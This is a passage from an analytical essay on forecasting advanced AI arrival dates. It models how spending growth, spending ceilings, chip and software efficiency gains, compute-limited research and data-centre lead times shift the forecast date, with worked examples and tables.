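After *t* years, spending has risen by *st* or by *h + yt*, whichever is smaller, and better chips and software have added *qt*. Developers can afford the requirement once the total reaches *G*, so:

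*arrival time = the larger of G ÷ (s + q) and (G − h) ÷ (q + y)*

The forecast wait is either how long it would take with no ceiling on spending or how long it would take if spending jumped to the ceiling today, whichever is longer. The date therefore depends on the growth rate of spending if the compute requirement is met before spending reaches the ceiling, and otherwise on the height of the ceiling.

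Suppose *s* is 0.4, *q* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.01. If the requirement is 4 OOMs away and the ceiling is 2 OOMs above current spending, the two waits are 4 years and 3.3 years, and the answer is the longer one, 4 years. Spending would reach the ceiling a year after that, so raising the ceiling would not change the answer.

If the requirement is 10 OOMs away, the waits are 10 and 13.1 years, and the date depends on the ceiling. Raising the ceiling by 1 OOM shortens the longer wait to 11.5 years. Faster spending growth has no effect, because spending would reach the same ceiling sooner and then grow only with the economy. The table gives the years until arrival when one input changes at a time.

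| Gap to the requirement | Original values | Spending grows 0.6 OOMs a year | Ceiling 1 OOM higher | Chips and software improve 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 7 OOMs | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 OOMs | 13.1 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 |

With the original values, the forecast date depends on the ceiling instead of spending growth once the gap reaches 5.1 orders of magnitude. A probabilistic forecast covers many possible gaps, so its early dates can depend on spending growth and its late dates on the ceiling, as in the Direct Approach.

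Once the date depends on the ceiling, each OOM added to the ceiling brings the date forward by 1 ÷ (*q* + *y*) years, or 1.6 years here. In Cotra's sheet, it brings the date forward by nearly four years, because effective compute grows by only 0.26 OOMs a year after spending reaches the ceiling. Davidson's ceiling for a single run is about 0.9 OOMs above the Direct Approach's median. With the values above, that difference shifts the date by at most 1.4 years.

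### Growth rates from past training runs

The value of 0.4 for spending growth comes from the historical record. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive of its time. The cost of hardware and energy for the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 OOMs, with a 90% interval of 0.29 to 0.47. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the cost estimates, but their growth rate was about the same, at 0.40 OOMs a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the paper had to estimate, raises the rate to 0.47.

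Epoch AI reached a similar figure by splitting the growth of training compute since 2018 into three parts.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 0.23 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 0.18 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 0.15 | 27% |

More chips and longer runs together raised the number of chip-hours by 0.41 OOMs a year. If the price of a chip-hour had stayed the same, higher spending would account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in compute.

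Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. If a three-month run lengthened 1.53-fold every year, it would last a full year after a little over three years. If run times stopped growing and companies kept adding chips at the old pace, *s* would fall to 0.23. Reaching a requirement 4 OOMs away would then take 4.8 years instead of 4, while reaching one 10 OOMs away would still take 13.1 years.

Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. These are 0.54 and 0.17 OOMs a year, which add up to almost exactly the 0.70 it reports for training compute. By these figures, spending again accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

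A constant growth rate has described past training compute fairly well. If compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest run would have used 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that the two models took 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch also finds that the growth of the largest runs slowed around 2018, and that a forecaster in mid-2020 could have defended extrapolating at any rate from threefold to sevenfold a year.

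The value of *q* is much less certain, mainly because of its software component. The standard estimate, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, or 0.48 OOMs. Adding 0.14 to 0.17 OOMs a year for hardware gives a *q* slightly above 0.6.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how much less compute a developer needs to match an ability that AI already has, which is probably easier than reaching a new one. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) implies a much lower rate. They retrained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025,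 and found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to only about 1.9-fold (0.27 OOMs) a year, but the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than the largest runs today.

If the requirement is 10 orders of magnitude away and the ceiling is 2 orders of magnitude above current spending, Patel and Han's software estimate gives an arrival time of about 19 years, while the bottom of MIRI's range gives about 6 years. The choice of software estimate can therefore shift the arrival time several times as much as a tenfold change in the ceiling.

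### When less spending also slows software

The arrival-time rule assumes that software improves at the same rate whatever developers spend. But software research needs experiments, which need chips, so slower spending growth may also lower *q*.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker study this possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and start from two equations:

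*Y = F(A × C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *A* is software efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second has the same form as the AI Futures Model's equation for software progress, but its only input is experiment compute. So if experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at *λ/β* times that rate.

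The next assumption is that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, *R*. Writing *g* for a growth rate, the equations then give:

*g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)*

Here *γ* is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, and research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. In the model, this is possible only if *γ* is also constant. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

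Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share almost the same training methods. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. Correcting for the inefficient mix of model size and data used to train some models raised this to 95%. The gains flattened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive. Most of the time horizons were also inferred from other benchmarks.

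The compute history is also rough. It combines estimates of OpenAI's research spending, drawn from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, with guesses about which chips the company had used and at what price.

In the main model, research staff contribute nothing to software progress. An appendix adds them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, slightly less than the main model's 50%. This version still counts only human researchers, so it leaves out the possibility that AI replaces missing experiments with better ideas.

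The same reasoning changes the arrival-time rule. Let *p* be the growth of FLOP per dollar and *k* the ratio *λ/β*. Each OOM of physical computation now brings *k* OOMs of software progress with it, so developers need to add only *G* ÷ (1 + *k*) OOMs of physical computation:

*arrival time = the larger of G ÷ ((1 + k)(s + p)) and (G ÷ (1 + k) − h) ÷ (p + y)*

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for *k* at OpenAI. If *p* is 0.14 and *s* is still 0.4, effective compute at first grows by 1.05 OOMs a year, close to the original example. The forecast changes little below the ceiling, where a requirement 4 OOMs away is met in 3.8 years. But a requirement 10 OOMs away is met in 20.9 years instead of 13.1. With these values, raising the ceiling by 1 OOM saves 6.7 years, compared with 1.6 in the simple rule.

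This version exaggerates the delay somewhat, because software progress would slow gradually. The paper assumes the adjustment takes months, which is reasonable while compute is growing fast, but at the ceiling physical compute grows by only 0.15 OOMs a year. If *λ* is 1, then two years after spending reaches the ceiling, software would still be improving more than 50% faster than its eventual rate. With this lag included, arrival takes about 19 years under the lower ceiling and 12.6 under the higher one.

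### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at nearly its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

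AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate is only two years, because AI makes more of the progress they require before the slowdown. Under the arrival-time rule, a ceiling also causes a longer delay when the gap is larger.

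The delays would be longer if extra compute brought diminishing gains in time horizon, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. With a curve fitted to that flattening, the forecast delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate is seven years.

More recent data weaken the assumption that progress is steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributes it to reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, the models' errors have fallen about seven times as fast as they did from 2022 through 2025. Nothing suggests that the growth rate of OpenAI's compute rose by nearly as much.

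In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and drew on computing power it hadn't been using. Six months of progress at the new rate equals about three and a half years at the old one. A two-year backlog plus the six months would account for two and a half of those years. The old rate also includes the stalled period, so normal progress may have been faster than that rate. If this explanation is right, compute and capability could still be proportional over several years, but a company's compute growth would be a poor guide to its progress in any single year.

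### Research that continues without more compute

In some other models, AI research can speed up even when the supply of chips stays fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that the outcome often depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does the research, better software also increases the research effort. In Davidson's illustration, if *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and progress accelerates sharply within five to eight months of automation. If *r* is below 1, improvements become harder to find faster than research effort grows, and progress fades. In the first case, neither spending growth nor a spending ceiling affects what happens after automation.

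The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI measures almost the same ratio, but it covers experiments and labour together, with labour given about two-thirds of the weight. If only labour grew, the ratio would be about 0.64, and progress would fade. That could be too pessimistic, because a better AI researcher may be worth much more than its gain in software efficiency suggests.

There is also evidence that past software progress relied on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, to innovations that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would miss many gains of this kind.

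Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with those from a year or less earlier, and their training runs grow only a few-fold in that time. In his invented example, a new set of algorithms appears 3.3 times as efficient as the previous year's, but only 2.5 times as efficient when both use the previous year's compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, the gain is nearly a quarter smaller, which would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9. Even a modest correction therefore matters if the true value is near the threshold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence could support either side, depending on the rest of the model.

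The past year's experience is evidence against the strictest compute limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that additional research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of AI progress without running into a shortage of compute. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which experiments are the only input. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and he only moderately raised his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is.

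Whitfill has since worked on models that allow for this feedback. In a July note for METR (2026), he and Tom Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered possible bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and running finished models, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

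Even with automated research, a collapse in spending could delay takeoff for a long time. In one modified version of the AI Futures Model, takeoff becomes about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times) if a company's compute falls to a tenth of its previous level and stays there. The forecast can therefore depend heavily on how much compute the company already has, even when it is insensitive to whether that compute keeps growing.

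### The time it takes to build

A company may have the money for more chips years before it can use them. Epoch AI argues that lead times (the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting AI model) will slow the growth of compute. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, and building an advanced one from scratch takes four to five.

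Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. It expects investors to expand in stages, checking the returns from each stage before paying for the next, so a longer lead time postpones every later stage.

In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 OOMs. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. A trillion dollars is only 1.8 OOMs above $15 billion, so a single extra year for each tenfold increase would add less than two years. The delays have to accumulate. A simple formula that reproduces both dates divides the growth rate by 1 + *x*, where *x* is the number of OOMs already gained:

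*years to gain x OOMs = x ÷ s + x² ÷ (2s)*

With *s* at 0.34, gaining 1.8 OOMs takes 5.3 years without the second term and 10.2 years with it.

In the original example, where *s* is 0.4 and *q* is fixed at 0.6, this slowdown makes the ceiling matter less. A requirement 4 OOMs away takes 4.7 years instead of 4. One 10 OOMs away still takes 13.1 years with the lower ceiling, because spending reaches that ceiling later but still before the requirement is met. Raising the ceiling by 1 OOM now saves only about four months, because the requirement is met before spending reaches the higher ceiling.

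The argument applies most directly to a company's total compute. Epoch AI noted that companies could keep increasing the compute of their largest runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI is also unsure how quickly lead times grow. Elsewhere in the essay, it estimates that they grow by eight months for each tenfold expansion, but it considers four months plausible. Four months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2032.

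There is little sign of the slowdown so far. The formula implies that OpenAI's compute would roughly double in the first year, yet the company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while most projects of that size take one to two years. Epoch AI's essay forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but *Trends in AI* now projects that it will have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Large sites open in stages, which may explain part of that difference.

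The longest delays, which come from building new chip factories, have not appeared yet. Epoch AI expects new factories to become necessary when a single company's investment in compute reaches about $300 billion, roughly 20 times OpenAI's in 2025.
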